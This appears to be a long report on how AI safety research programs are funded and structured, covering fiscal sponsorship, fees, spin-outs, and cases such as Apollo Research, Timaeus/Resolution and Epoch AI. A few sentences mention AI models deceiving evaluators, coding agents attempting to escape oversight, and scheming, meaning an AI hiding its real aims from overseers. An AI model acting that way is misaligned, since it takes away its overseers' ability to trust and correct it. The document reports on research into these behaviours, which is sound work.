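The sponsor controls the money, but if it or the program promised donors that their gifts would support a particular purpose, charity law can prevent the sponsor from using them for something else. This protection depends on the promise because, as Nonprofit Brief explains, a line in the sponsor's accounts with the program's name on it is not a legal restriction. The founding funder should therefore state the purpose in the grant agreement, and the program should state it in every appeal to other donors. If the sponsor breaks a restriction, the state attorney general can go to court, but the program can't make the attorney general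 act.

The restriction also usually applies to the work rather than the people doing it. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Donor Intent* argues that a sponsor could put someone else in charge of a project without telling the donor, much as any charity can replace its staff. This could surprise a founding funder who chose the program because of two or three researchers. Paying in yearly installments gives the funder some protection, because it can withhold the next payment if those researchers leave.

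US law on fiscal sponsorship may soon become more explicit. The tax code does not mention the practice, according to *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the House Ways and Means Committee's summary of a bill it was considering. The bill would require sponsors to report, for most projects, the amount made available, the activities, a responsible officer, and the start and end dates, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721*. The committee approved it 23 to 15 in July 2026, according to *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through Ways and Means Committee* (2026), from Rep. Lloyd Smucker's office. Supporters want to expose groups that use sponsors to hide their funding. Nonprofit leaders asked Congress to withdraw the bill so that they could help rewrite it, Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026) reported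 in August.

The Treasury is seeking similar disclosures through Form 990, the public annual return that charities file. A Treasury lawyer said in May that the IRS would define fiscal sponsorship for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy*. The form can change even if the bill fails, so a program that joins a sponsor now should assume its budget and activities may become public.

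### Donor-advised funds and paid operations support

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity for a donor's future giving. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The charity legally owns the money, as a fiscal sponsor does, but a fiscal sponsor serves people who are doing the work and can hire researchers or sign leases for them, which a donor-advised fund won't do.

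Many donor-advised funds give only to public charities, so their money reaches an unincorporated program through its fiscal sponsor. The program therefore depends on its sponsor's reputation. Simani (2026) reported in the ProPublica article *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* that large donor-advised fund providers can block gifts to a charity with little or no explanation. Several blocked gifts to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, after the Justice Department charged it with fraud. About a quarter of individual giving in the United States passes through donor-advised funds. If their providers blocked a fiscal sponsor, every project inside it would lose access to that money.

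Paid operations support covers bookkeeping, payroll or recruitment for an organization that already exists. The client keeps its own money, employs its own staff and bears its own legal risk. Colvin and Petit include one version as Model F, in which a sponsor does the paperwork for a group that has its own charitable status. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Fiscal Sponsorship Models and How They Evolved* says the sponsor has to charge less than the service costs, or the IRS may treat it as a business. Operations support doesn't help a program that has nowhere to receive a grant, but it can help one that has left its sponsor and doesn't want to hire a finance department.

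### The fee and the break-even point

Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on its size, complexity and number of employees. For the imaginary program, that is $100,000 to $200,000 a year, or $300,000 to $600,000 of the $6 million seed grant. At 10%, the program can afford nine people instead of ten, and a funder who wants it to have $2 million after the fee has to give about $2.2 million.

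Other sponsors charge more. Rethink Priorities' fees typically start at 14%, or $280,000 on $2 million, according to its *Special Projects* page. The Astera Institute gives 10% to 20% as the usual range across sponsors. Some donors won't cover that much. The Foresight Institute, for instance, caps overhead at 10%, so someone else would have to pay the rest of a 14% fee.

An independent charity has no sponsor's fee, but it has to buy or hire its own accounting, payroll, insurance and legal advice. Leaving begins to save money when the fee is larger than that cost:

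break-even budget = yearly cost of own administration ÷ sponsor's fee rate

The cost of administration is the uncertain part. It might be $200,000, the program's usual cost per person, if one administrator is enough and that sum also covers the outside accountant and the insurance. A more cautious estimate is $400,000, the cost of two people.

| Sponsor's fee | Break-even if administration costs $200,000 | Break-even if it costs $400,000 |
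|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 million | $8 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $4 million |
| 14% | $1.4 million | $2.9 million |

A 14% fee looks close to what the service costs to provide, based on a rough comparison with Rethink Priorities. In 2024, it sponsored or incubated seven projects with a combined forecast spending of $6.45 million. Its team for such projects had five members at the end of 2025. If the team was about the same size in 2024, each member served about $1.3 million of project spending. At that ratio, the imaginary program would need one and a half administrators, who would cost about $310,000, slightly more than the fee. However, the team also runs hiring rounds and events, and a program that needed less of this could manage with fewer people.

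The sponsor's own budget gives a much higher estimate. Rethink Priorities expected to spend $5.75 million in 2025, with $1.9 million, or a third, going to core operations. At the same share, the imaginary program would pay about $670,000 a year, but an organization with five research departments probably needs more central staff than a single team does.

Groups without employees can reach the break-even point on a very small budget. The Grassroots Fund's *Fiscal Sponsorships* page, written for small volunteer groups, puts it at about $25,000 a year, because a group with no payroll has little to administer. The Trust for Conservation Innovation notes that percentage fees rise with a project's revenue, so larger projects should compare the alternatives.

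A staffed research program paying a 10% fee probably starts to save money by leaving its sponsor when its budget reaches $2 million to $4 million a year. The threshold is likely toward the top of that range, because the calculation omits the one-time cost of leaving and the leaders' time, and a growing program may be able to negotiate a lower fee. The imaginary program is at the bottom of the range, and a six-person version would be well below it. On a $1.2 million budget, the fee would be $120,000, which is less than the cost of one administrator. The six might still want their own charity so that they have more control, but it would not save them money.

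### Sponsors that take AI safety projects

Ashgro is the most specialized option. It looks for AI safety projects that depend on donations and are temporary or too small to run a charity, such as an independent researcher with a grant or a new policy group of five people. It can work with projects in most countries. Its home page lists clients including the research group Timaeus and AI Safety Info, a website that answers questions about AI risks. Ashgro was still offering sponsorship to new projects in early 2026, and *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, listed it that spring.

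Rethink Priorities provides more services, which may justify its higher fee. It can employ people through its American and British entities, run hiring rounds and arrange visas, and 32 of its visa applications had succeeded by the end of 2025. Epoch AI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, both started there before becoming independent. It was still accepting expressions of interest in 2026. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 and supported 15 projects, or about one in 13. Some of the others may have withdrawn or been unsuitable, so this is not quite an acceptance rate, but a program should still apply well before its grant arrives.

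Convergence Analysis, a US charity that researches AI safety and governance, hosts a handful of outside teams alongside its own work. It invites applications from groups working on AI safety, AI governance or existential risk from AI, and asks applicants who is funding them and on what timeline. Research organizations sometimes sponsor a single project. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, sponsored the Safe AI Forum until the forum became independent.

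Programs can also use a sponsor from outside the field. The Players Philanthropy Fund has more than 600 projects and is simple to join, according to *Founder Toolkit*. It may know little about AI research, but its income doesn't depend on AI safety donors. Ashgro relies on those donors because it pays for its operations mainly with a percentage of its projects' grants. If several of them cut back at once, both the projects and Ashgro, which employs their staff, would lose money.

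### Does sponsorship make a program durable?

The argument for durability is that an established charity will outlast a three-year grant. A program inside one doesn't have to dissolve when a project ends or a leader leaves. The agent foundations researchers benefited somewhat from this. After they left MIRI, Ashgro could receive grants for Sam Eisenstat's work and for AFFINE without anyone setting up a new charity.

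A sponsor preserves the program's legal home for as long as the sponsor itself survives, but it normally adds no money of its own. If the imaginary program has not found another donor by the end of its third year, even a financially healthy sponsor will have to end the staff's contracts.

The largest recent closure of a sponsor affected more than 600 groups. In February 2024 the board of the Open Collective Foundation, a US sponsor, announced that it would dissolve the charity at the end of the year. In a letter to its projects, the foundation promised to let them close or move elsewhere gradually while it paid its debts and spent its remaining funds as the law required. The sponsorship program ended on September 30, according to an update by the Open Collective Foundation (2024). By October the foundation had one employee left to handle the dissolution.

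The groups had about seven months. That was probably enough for a group with little money and no staff that could join another sponsor quickly. A ten-person program might have managed it with difficulty. The Astera Institute suggests planning a departure three to six months in advance, but CEA allowed at least a year to leave Effective Ventures. The groups couldn't simply withdraw their balances, because money that belongs to a charity has to stay in charitable use.

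The planned wind-down of Effective Ventures is slower and has given its projects years to make other arrangements. In both cases, even a program that had expected to stay with its sponsor permanently would have had to move.

A sponsor can also spend a project's money on something else. In April 2022, California's attorney general announced that the sponsor ZeroDivide and its directors and officers had agreed to a judgment against them over the misuse of donations meant for projects. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Stipulated Judgment Against Fiscal Sponsor for Misspending Donations* presents the case as a warning to sponsors that use project funds for purposes such as their own running costs. An official in the attorney general's office called the diversion of sponsored funds "an issue that many regulators are now seeing regularly", according to LexBlog.

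A judgment does not guarantee that a project recovers its money. Nonprofit Brief warns that if the sponsor is insolvent, the legal claim may survive when the cash is gone. This risk applies to both models until the money has reached the project. Model A adds another risk, because all the projects belong to one legal entity and a large claim arising from one of them can threaten the organization that employs everyone else.

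AI safety has also lost a support organization of this kind. AI Safety Support offered newcomers coaching, fiscal sponsorship and other help before it closed. A commenter on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* blamed the closure entirely on a lack of funding. One of the organization's leaders went on to start Ashgro, which continued the fiscal sponsorship, but that depended on someone being willing to start again.

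Closures and diversions attract more attention than the many arrangements that end quietly, so these cases don't show how often sponsors fail, but they do show that a program should investigate a sponsor as carefully as the sponsor investigates the program. The City of San Francisco's *Choosing a Fiscal Sponsor* advises groups to confirm that a sponsor is in good standing with the state's tax board, secretary of state and charity registry. A program can also read the sponsor's Form 990 and ask whether the sponsor has enough cash to cover the restricted funds it should be holding.

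### What the agreement should provide

The sponsor should have to give longer notice than the program does. Six months is a reasonable minimum for a staffed program, with immediate termination allowed only for listed causes such as illegal conduct. In a Model A departure, staff usually resign from the sponsor and sign contracts with the new host that start the next day, so visas and benefits have to be ready by then. The program also needs enough money to keep running through the notice period. Six months of the imaginary program costs $1 million, so if its account holds only $300,000, the staff will have less than two months.

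The agreement should say that the sponsor holds the program's money for a stated purpose, accounts for it separately and will grant the remaining balance to a suitable new host. The promise to grant the balance is contractual and doesn't make the program the owner of the money. The new host has to be able to use the money for the same charitable purpose, and some sponsors will pay only another 501(c)(3) organization. If the new host is a charity still waiting for its tax status, the program can delay the move, or the sponsor can monitor how the new host spends the grant.

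Even when everyone cooperates, a delay in transferring the money can cause trouble. Under Social Good Fund's *Terminating Your Sponsorship Agreement*, the sponsor checks the project's accounts, works out the balance, and sends the money on or near the 20th of the following month. If the imaginary program waited two months for its money, it would need about $333,000 from elsewhere to pay salaries and bills. A clause that releases most of the balance on the day of departure, and the rest once the accounts are final, would avoid this.

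Intellectual property needs its own clause because a Model A sponsor may own everything the staff produce. The clause should cover code, datasets, the program's name, its website and its accounts with computing providers, and oblige the sponsor to transfer them to the new host. Publishing code under an open license from the start gives the researchers the right to keep using it even if the transfer fails. Equipment matters less, but sponsors' terms for it differ. Social Good Fund usually lets a departing project take what it bought, but keeps the equipment if the project closes.

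A successor clause sets out who takes over the program if the sponsor closes first. It names another charity that has reviewed the program and is willing in principle to take it, or gives the program's committee a fixed time to choose one. It can also require the sponsor to share its accounts every year and to warn the program if the sponsor's reserves fall below an agreed level or it loses its good standing. The named charity can still refuse, so the program should ask it to confirm its consent every year.

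Foundation and government grants may require the donor's permission to transfer unspent money. If the program has several donors, getting their permission could take longer than the notice period. The founding funder can avoid adding to this delay if its original grant agreement already permits a transfer to any qualified charity that takes over the research.

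## Becoming an independent organization

A spin-out is a project that leaves its host and becomes a separate legal organization. The host may be a fiscal sponsor, a university or another research group. A program may spin out because it has outgrown its host or because their purposes turn out to differ. Its staff, money and property move under an agreement with the host.

### What counts as a spin-out

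Renaming an organization does not by itself change its legal status. About two weeks after launching Sequent, a nonprofit for alignment research, its founders renamed it Resolution because a startup had begun using the same name a month earlier, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. But renames and spin-outs often coincide. ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models inside the Alignment Research Center, announced in September 2023 that it would leave, then became a standalone nonprofit and took the name METR that December.

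In a merger, an organization joins another and gives up its separate existence. Timaeus, a small research group, did this in 2026 when it became part of Resolution. Other founders of Resolution came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They appear to have resigned and started afresh, since Resolution announced their arrival but no transfer of money or programs from AISI.

People who resign leave behind everything their employer owns. If the imaginary program's ten researchers resigned while $1 million of the seed grant was unspent, they would have to start fundraising from zero unless the funder and the host agreed to transfer the balance to their new organization.

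### The steps in order

The program's leaders and the host first have to agree to separate. Sentient Futures began as AI for Animals, a program within Hive, a nonprofit for animal advocates. According to *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*, the hardest part was making the decision and talking about it. Hive had leaned toward keeping the program, but experienced operations staff warned that long-term sponsorship is a burden for a small charity and leaves it unclear who owns what. After deciding to separate, the leaders drew up a shared plan that gave each task a deadline and a person responsible for it.

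The new organization then needs a board to replace the sponsor's. The board hires and can dismiss the director, approves the budget and is responsible for legal compliance. Leaders of the former host often stay involved. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, joined the Safe AI Forum's board in a personal capacity when the forum left FAR.AI, and the head of Sentient Futures kept a seat on Hive's board. This preserves experience, but someone with duties to both organizations should not vote on how to divide money or property between them.

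In the United States, founders create the legal entity by filing articles of incorporation with a state. A charity's articles have to limit it to charitable purposes and commit its remaining assets to charity if it closes. Once incorporated, the organization can open a bank account and sign contracts. Hive advises incorporating at the start of a calendar year if possible, which saves one year of paperwork.

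Some programs need more than one legal entity. 80,000 Hours told a reader that it set up a company alongside its British charity because the Charity Commission does not regard all of its work as clearly charitable. One example is career advice for someone considering a job at a for-profit company.

A US organization next applies to the IRS for 501(c)(3) status, which can take months. While Sentient Futures waited, Hive stopped running it as an internal project and passed money to the new entity through grants, much as a Model C sponsor does. The Safe AI Forum instead waited for its status before moving its activities, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Waiting suits a program with ten salaries to pay, because donors can give directly to the new employer from its first payday. After approval, the IRS can take up to two months to add a charity to its public registry,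 and some software discounts require that listing.

The staff can then move to the new employer. When CEA planned to spin off its support for AI safety student groups, it reduced the uncertainty for a second co-founder by offering to pay for work done before the separation. It also did not expect candidates to commit until the new organization had enough funding, and it left open the option of using a fiscal sponsor instead.

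The host has to work out the final balance while still paying some of the program's bills, so Hive recommends separating the bank accounts early. Moving digital property is tedious. Hive and Sentient Futures separated nearly all of the email, passwords, project plans and databases they had shared. If the new organization is a company, it normally has to pay the host charity for the assets it takes.

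### How long it takes and what it costs

A spin-out usually takes between eight months and a year and a half:

| Organization | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | From announcing the plan to announcing the new nonprofit, 2023 | 2.5 months |
| Giving What We Can | From announcement in December 2023 to completion on August 31, 2024 | About 8 months |
| Sentient Futures | From decision to full independence | About 9 months |
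| 80,000 Hours | From announcement in December 2023 to completion on April 1, 2025 | About 15 months |

The figures for METR and 80,000 Hours are probably too low, because some of the work must have come before their first announcements. *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2023) reports that the organization began looking into a departure in May 2023, almost two years before it finished. 80,000 Hours was also searching for a chief executive and needed new administrative staff. Giving What We Can took about half as long after its announcement to leave the same parent charity, although it set up entities in both the US and the UK.

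Hive deliberately went slowly but thinks that three to five months would often be enough, especially if the new organization already has charitable status. CEA aimed for four months. Both figures estimate how fast a small project could move. The imaginary program has ten employees and at least one large restricted grant, so it should allow nine to 15 months. If it wants six months as an independent organization before the seed grant ends, it has to make the decision sometime from the 15th to the 21st month.

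Figures for what it costs to become independent are harder to find than figures for how long it takes. CEA offered its co-founder $50 to $80 an hour, or roughly $35,000 to $55,000 for four months of full-time work. For the imaginary program, suppose that two leaders each spend half their time for nine months on the move to independence. At $200,000 per person per year, their time costs $150,000. Another $50,000 for lawyers, an accountant and duplicate subscriptions brings the one-time cost to $200,000.

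The first independent budget also has to include administration and a reserve. For the nine people that $2 million supports inside a sponsor charging 10%, a rough budget for the first year outside is:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Nine people and their research costs | $1,800,000 |
| Administration | $300,000 |
| One-time cost of the move | $200,000 |
| One-third of a six-month reserve | $350,000 |
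| Total | $2,650,000 |

The program therefore has to raise about a third more in that year than before. It could raise less if its sponsor transfers a large balance, but it would need considerably more to build up 12 months of reserves, as 80,000 Hours aims to do. A founding funder that encourages a spin-out without increasing its grant is in effect asking the program to lay off staff.

### When to leave

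Hive's main advice is to start a spin-out sooner. According to the account of the Sentient Futures spin-out, "If you are already debating whether it's time, it probably is." Shared systems become harder to separate as a project grows, and Hive found it easier to concentrate on its own mission after Sentient Futures left.

The delay also confused people outside the two organizations. Some funders were not sure whether Hive and Sentient Futures were the same organization, which can complicate a grant. Job advertisements for Sentient Futures carried Hive's branding. The teams eventually changed their job titles and websites, and wore their own organization's shirts at events.

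This advice comes from one case, in which sponsorship was a side activity for the host. A specialist such as Ashgro keeps its projects' identities separate from the start and has no research mission of its own that they could distract from. Hive's account also has little on the cost of separating early. A program that becomes a charity in its first year has to pay for a board, accounts and insurance before anyone knows whether its research is worth continuing. At the imaginary program's budget, a sponsor that charges 10% costs about the same as independence, or less. The program should leave early if its host's purpose differs from its own, as happened with Hive. Otherwise it can wait until it has a second large funder or a budget well above $2 million.

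The Safe AI Forum avoided much of the debate because both sides had always meant the sponsorship to be temporary. The forum organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries. It joined FAR.AI in 2023, used its host's experience to build its own capacity, and had left by May 2025. A founding funder can arrange something similar by writing into the seed grant agreement a date on which the program and its sponsor must decide whether to separate.

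### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, became a public benefit corporation when it left its fiscal sponsor in January 2026. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares to investors.

Apollo Research (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Demand for its research and testing was growing quickly, and Apollo thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Safety research and tools were far behind what was needed, which called for a much larger organization. Apollo also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to shape it. Ten investors, led by 50Y, funded the company's first round. They include Juniper Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and Macroscopic Ventures, which is also one of the field's large donors.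 Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

#### Paying for the charity's property

Donors had paid for the research that the new company wanted to use, and a charity cannot simply give its property to a business. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that value. Apollo plans to put the nonprofit's remaining money toward related purposes, such as building the field of AI evaluations, but had not settled the details as of January.

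This procedure is sound, but the announcement gave neither the price nor the valuer's name. Research property is hard to value before it has earned anything. Anyone can already use published papers and open code, so most of the value lies in unpublished tools and products that might never sell. A low estimate would transfer some of the donors' money to the shareholders. Apollo had at least warned its donors by publicly discussing a possible conversion since 2023. A founding funder that wants more protection can ask in the original grant agreement to see any valuation before a sale.

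#### Who would defend the mission

Apollo reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. These are the third seat on the original three-seat board and the sixth seat, if the board grows that large. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

Mission directors would therefore hold one of three board votes at first, then one of five, and later two of six. The other directors can outvote them at every size unless they have a veto, and the announcement mentions none. Their main power may be that they can object without breaching their duties to shareholders, and resign publicly if the board ignores them. Apollo was still working on further safeguards.

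#### Revenue and the choice of research

A program can last longer on income from customers than on grants, because it does not have to persuade a foundation every three years that its question still matters. A client that depends on a monitoring tool has a reason to renew every year, while a founding funder may lose interest in the problem. Apollo's market should also grow as companies give AI agents more work.

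The protection is weaker than it looks because Apollo's sales, like much of the field's philanthropic money, depend on the AI industry. A slump there could reduce both kinds of income in the same year. Providing a service also costs money. If the imaginary program charged each client $100,000 a year and spent $70,000 of that on engineers, computing and support, $30,000 would be left for research. Even the six-person version of the program would need 40 clients to cover its cost of $1.2 million a year.

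Another risk is that customers decide what the researchers study. Apollo's product, Watcher, blocks or analyzes mistakes by AI coding agents. The problems it addresses range from leaked passwords to an AI system's attempts to escape oversight, and a typical buyer probably cares more about the passwords. Apollo also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies whose models it tests, because they are potential customers.

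Apollo has rules against the crudest form of this conflict. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges the market price for its work, refuses payment that depends on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. These rules help keep the results honest, but they don't affect which questions are studied, so an evaluator could report every result truthfully and still never study a danger that no client wants to know about.

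The early evidence is mildly encouraging. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described a shift at Apollo Research toward basic research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers. The company wanted to learn whether future models will develop bad aims by default, and now ranked its evaluations second to that. It was also opening an office in Washington for its policy work. A company that followed its customers would hardly have made those choices. But the update came four months after the conversion, when Apollo had investors' money to spend. The test will come when investors want growth and Apollo must decide whether its next researcher works on the product or on a question with no buyer. Apollo's directors could track this by publishing the share of research time spent on questions no customer has paid for.

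A program can earn money without becoming a company. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, sells research and consulting and uses any profit mainly to subsidize its public work. Becoming a company makes sense mostly when a program needs investment to build a product. It would not help a program like the agent foundations group, which has little that a company would want to buy.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus began with an idea that only a few people were studying, that neural networks might acquire new abilities in distinct stages. Its founders thought that researchers who could detect these stages might notice a dangerous ability as it emerged. They drew on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe. The theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its loss landscape, the surface that shows how the network's errors change as its internal settings change.

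A 2023 summit, with about 40 participants in person and 140 online, led to a research agenda. The team, which had no other funding at the time, then asked for money on Manifund for a six-month project to find out whether the idea was viable. *Announcing Timaeus* (Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reported a $142,000 grant led by four individual donors and regrantors, with Ashgro as fiscal sponsor.

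The research did well enough to attract larger funders. Working with academics in Melbourne and elsewhere, the team showed that small language models do pass through distinct stages during training, and extended its methods to models with billions of parameters. By early 2025 Timaeus had doubled from four people to eight and had about $2.5 million for the year. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) lists $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy that January. If Timaeus counted all of that toward 2025, Open Philanthropy supplied about 62% of the budget.

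Small donors could not have funded the program at this size. Timaeus made a second appeal on Manifund, partly to extend its runway from six months to a year. It asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, according to its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). It did not complete all four of the projects it had proposed. Grants from AISI, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the rest of its runway.

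In 2026, Timaeus and researchers from AISI's alignment team founded Resolution. The AISI team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million funding program. Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, leads the research at Resolution. The founders included three of the four members of Timaeus's original core team. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured university post for this work.

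Resolution gave several reasons for forming one large organization. The founders expected results in one area to fill gaps in another. Learning theory, for example, might show when to intervene in a model's training, while AISI's work on supervising AI systems might show what the intervention should aim for. One organization could also pay only once for the security that AI companies may demand before giving outsiders access to their best models, and would raise money more easily than several small ones. The founders chose not to join an AI company because they might need to warn the public loudly and thought the companies' safety research had narrowed to too few approaches.

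The team behind Resolution had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Six weeks after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Of this, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution described Coefficient Giving as its sole initial funder, and hopes to raise more from a mix of sources once it has results.

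#### A handover or greater dependence?

For the donors who gave $142,000 in 2023, the handover succeeded. It had arguably succeeded by 2025, when Timaeus had three institutional funders. The program no longer needs the donors, most of the founders still work on the question, and an institution with far more money has taken it on.

The merger made the program more dependent on a single funder. Coefficient Giving provided perhaps 62% of Timaeus's budget and provides all of Resolution's. The learning theory research and the AISI team's research also used to have separate employers, one of them a government, but now a change of priorities at Coefficient Giving could stop both. Resolution gives its research directors considerable freedom over hiring and direction. This protects a small team from the rest of the organization, but it wouldn't help if Resolution lost its only funder.

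The size of the grant gives Resolution time. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 people within two years. At the imaginary program's $200,000 a person, 80 people would cost $16 million a year, and the base would last almost seven years. But Resolution pays well above nonprofit salaries and plans to use a lot of computing. At $500,000 a person, the base would support 80 people for about two years and eight months.

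Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends largely on when very powerful AI arrives. The founders think that could happen within a few years. If it does, a fast start matters more than a second funder in 2030. If it takes 15 years, the field may regret putting several research groups into one organization with one source of money.

Training is another weakness. Timaeus hired research assistants and planned a university course in Melbourne. Resolution said at its launch that it did not intend to recruit people who still needed substantial mentorship, and admitted that it might inadvertently reduce opportunities for them. Its agent foundations team has since said it will take interns, so its policy may be changing.

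### Legal and financial independence

An organization is legally independent if its own board controls its budget, staff and property. It is financially independent if it could continue its main work after losing its largest funder. A spin-out provides only legal independence. Resolution has been legally independent since its first day but has no financial independence.

The share of income from the largest funder is the simplest measure, and Epoch AI publishes enough to calculate it. Epoch left Rethink Priorities in early 2025 and became a charity with its own four-member board. Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Leaving out one Schmidt Sciences grant for which it gives no amount, the totals up to October 2026 are:

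| Period | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to December 2024 | $13.2 million | $0.2 million | 99% |
| 2025 | $8.6 million | $1.4 million | 86% |
| January to October 2026 | $26.1 million | $0.6 million | 98% |
| Whole period | $47.8 million | $2.2 million | 96% |

Epoch diversified a little in its first year of independence, then became almost as dependent on Coefficient Giving as before. The list omits small donations and fees from paid work, but these do not change the result much. Epoch's clients have included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch AI (2026) reported that it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's listed grants make up about 83% of that. Epoch would fail the organization test, which requires this share to be less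 than half.

A high share does not always mean that an organization would collapse, because it may raise more than it spends. A second measure is how much of its spending the other income would cover:

coverage = yearly income from everyone else ÷ yearly spending

In 2025 Epoch spent $5 million and raised about $1.7 million from sources other than Coefficient Giving, enough to cover about 35% of its spending. That would have paid for about seven of its 21 full-time staff, at an average cost of roughly $240,000 each. In total, Epoch raised $5.3 million more than it spent that year. If it held all of that surplus in cash and its other income continued, it could have kept the full staff for about 19 months without Coefficient Giving.

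For the 2026 renewal, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years. The $22.7 million grant in October is almost exactly a third of that, so it looks like the first annual payment. The other donors on the list have given a total of $2.2 million in more than four years. If the funding ends in 2029 without another renewal, Epoch will have to raise about ten times that total every year from other sources, or shrink.

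Epoch would still have been foolish to refuse the money just to improve a ratio. The grant pays for work that would not otherwise happen, and three years is a long time to look for other income. But the risk grows as the permanent staff grows, so an organization in this position should know in advance which seven or ten people it would keep and what they would do.

Dependence on one funder can discourage other donors. When 80,000 Hours announced its spin-out in 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying for 80% of its general budget. A commenter asked why anyone else should donate if Open Philanthropy would keep the organization going anyway. The board can also reflect this dependence. One of the five directors that 80,000 Hours (2025) named for its new company worked at Open Philanthropy. That director had once worked at 80,000 Hours, knew it well, and could not control the board alone, but the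 organization still had close ties to its main funder after leaving its parent organization.

FAR.AI has spread its support more widely. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and its principal supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having several funders is only reassuring if the smaller ones could keep a useful part of the organization running on their own. For the imaginary program's six-person charity, half the budget is $600,000 a year, which would pay for three people, or perhaps two after administrative costs.

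## Placing researchers in university positions

Universities pay many of their professors from tuition, public money and endowments, so a researcher who becomes a professor no longer depends on the founding funder for a salary. This is attractive to a program that would otherwise become a charity with one large donor. But universities also employ many researchers whose jobs end when a grant does, and outsiders can easily mistake one kind of job for the other.

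### Who pays when the grant ends

University research posts differ mainly in who pays once the original grant has run out:

| Arrangement | Who pays during the grant | Who pays afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc or fellow on grant money | The funder | Nobody, unless the researcher finds another grant |
| Center on grant money | One or more funders | Nobody, unless the center raises more |
| Subsidized faculty line | The funder, for part or all of the cost | The university |
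| Endowed chair | The income from an invested gift | The same income |

A postdoc has a doctorate and works in somebody else's research group, often for only a year or two. A research fellow may have more freedom but usually has the same kind of funding. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, granted $200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt in Jakob Foerster's new lab on multi-agent learning at Oxford.

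The timing of grants matters a great deal to researchers on short contracts. The National Academies' *Progress Toward Implementation of the 2013 Decadal Survey* (2020), a report on American solar and space physics, describes a student who hopes to graduate in May and is too early to apply for a yearly grant with a March deadline. The next chance comes near the end of the student's first year as a postdoc, and the answer comes about eight months later, when a two-year contract is almost over.

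A center is a named research group within a university, with a director and its own budget. Even a large, famous center may have no permanent posts.

A faculty line is a post in the university's permanent budget. In the United States, a new professor usually starts on the tenure track, a trial period of several years. After granting tenure, the university can dismiss the professor only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. A funder can subsidize the salary during the trial period, with the university paying it afterward. To endow a chair, a donor gives a larger sum, which the university invests, and the income pays for the professorship indefinitely.

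Only subsidized faculty lines and endowed chairs are designed to outlast the grant. A center can survive for decades, but someone has to keep winning grants for it.

### How a subsidized line works

In the early 2000s, American space science was an important field that, like AI safety, belonged to no single university department. Physicists, astronomers and electrical engineers all studied the space around the Earth, but their departments had little reason to replace a space scientist who retired.

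The National Academies' *Education and Public Outreach*, part of a 2003 survey of the field, estimated that the country had about 100 tenure-track faculty in that field. The survey committee proposed adding 20 more in "bridged positions", four a year for five years. Government agencies would pay part of each professor's salary and research costs for three to five years. The university would then take over if its normal review went well and the professor's group had become self-sustaining.

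The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, opened a competition along these lines in 2004. Under the latest terms, in NSF's *Faculty Development in geoSpace Science (FDSS)* (2023), the process runs as follows:

1. A university applies through someone who has the authority to hire, such as a dean, a provost or the head of a department. It must be able to grant tenure, and it can submit only one proposal.
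2. The proposal explains which courses the new professor will develop and how the post fits the university's long-term plans. It can't name a candidate.
3. NSF chooses the winners with the help of outside reviewers, and tries to decide within six months.
4. The university runs an open search and has one year to hire. People who already have a tenure-track post are not eligible.
5. NSF can ask for the new professor's record and research plans to confirm that they belong to the field.
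6. NSF pays up to $300,000 a year for five years, including overhead. This covers salary for the nine-month academic year, benefits and training.
7. Before the five years end, the university considers the professor for tenure. If its rules don't allow a decision that early, it holds an interim review.
8. The university pays the salary from then on.

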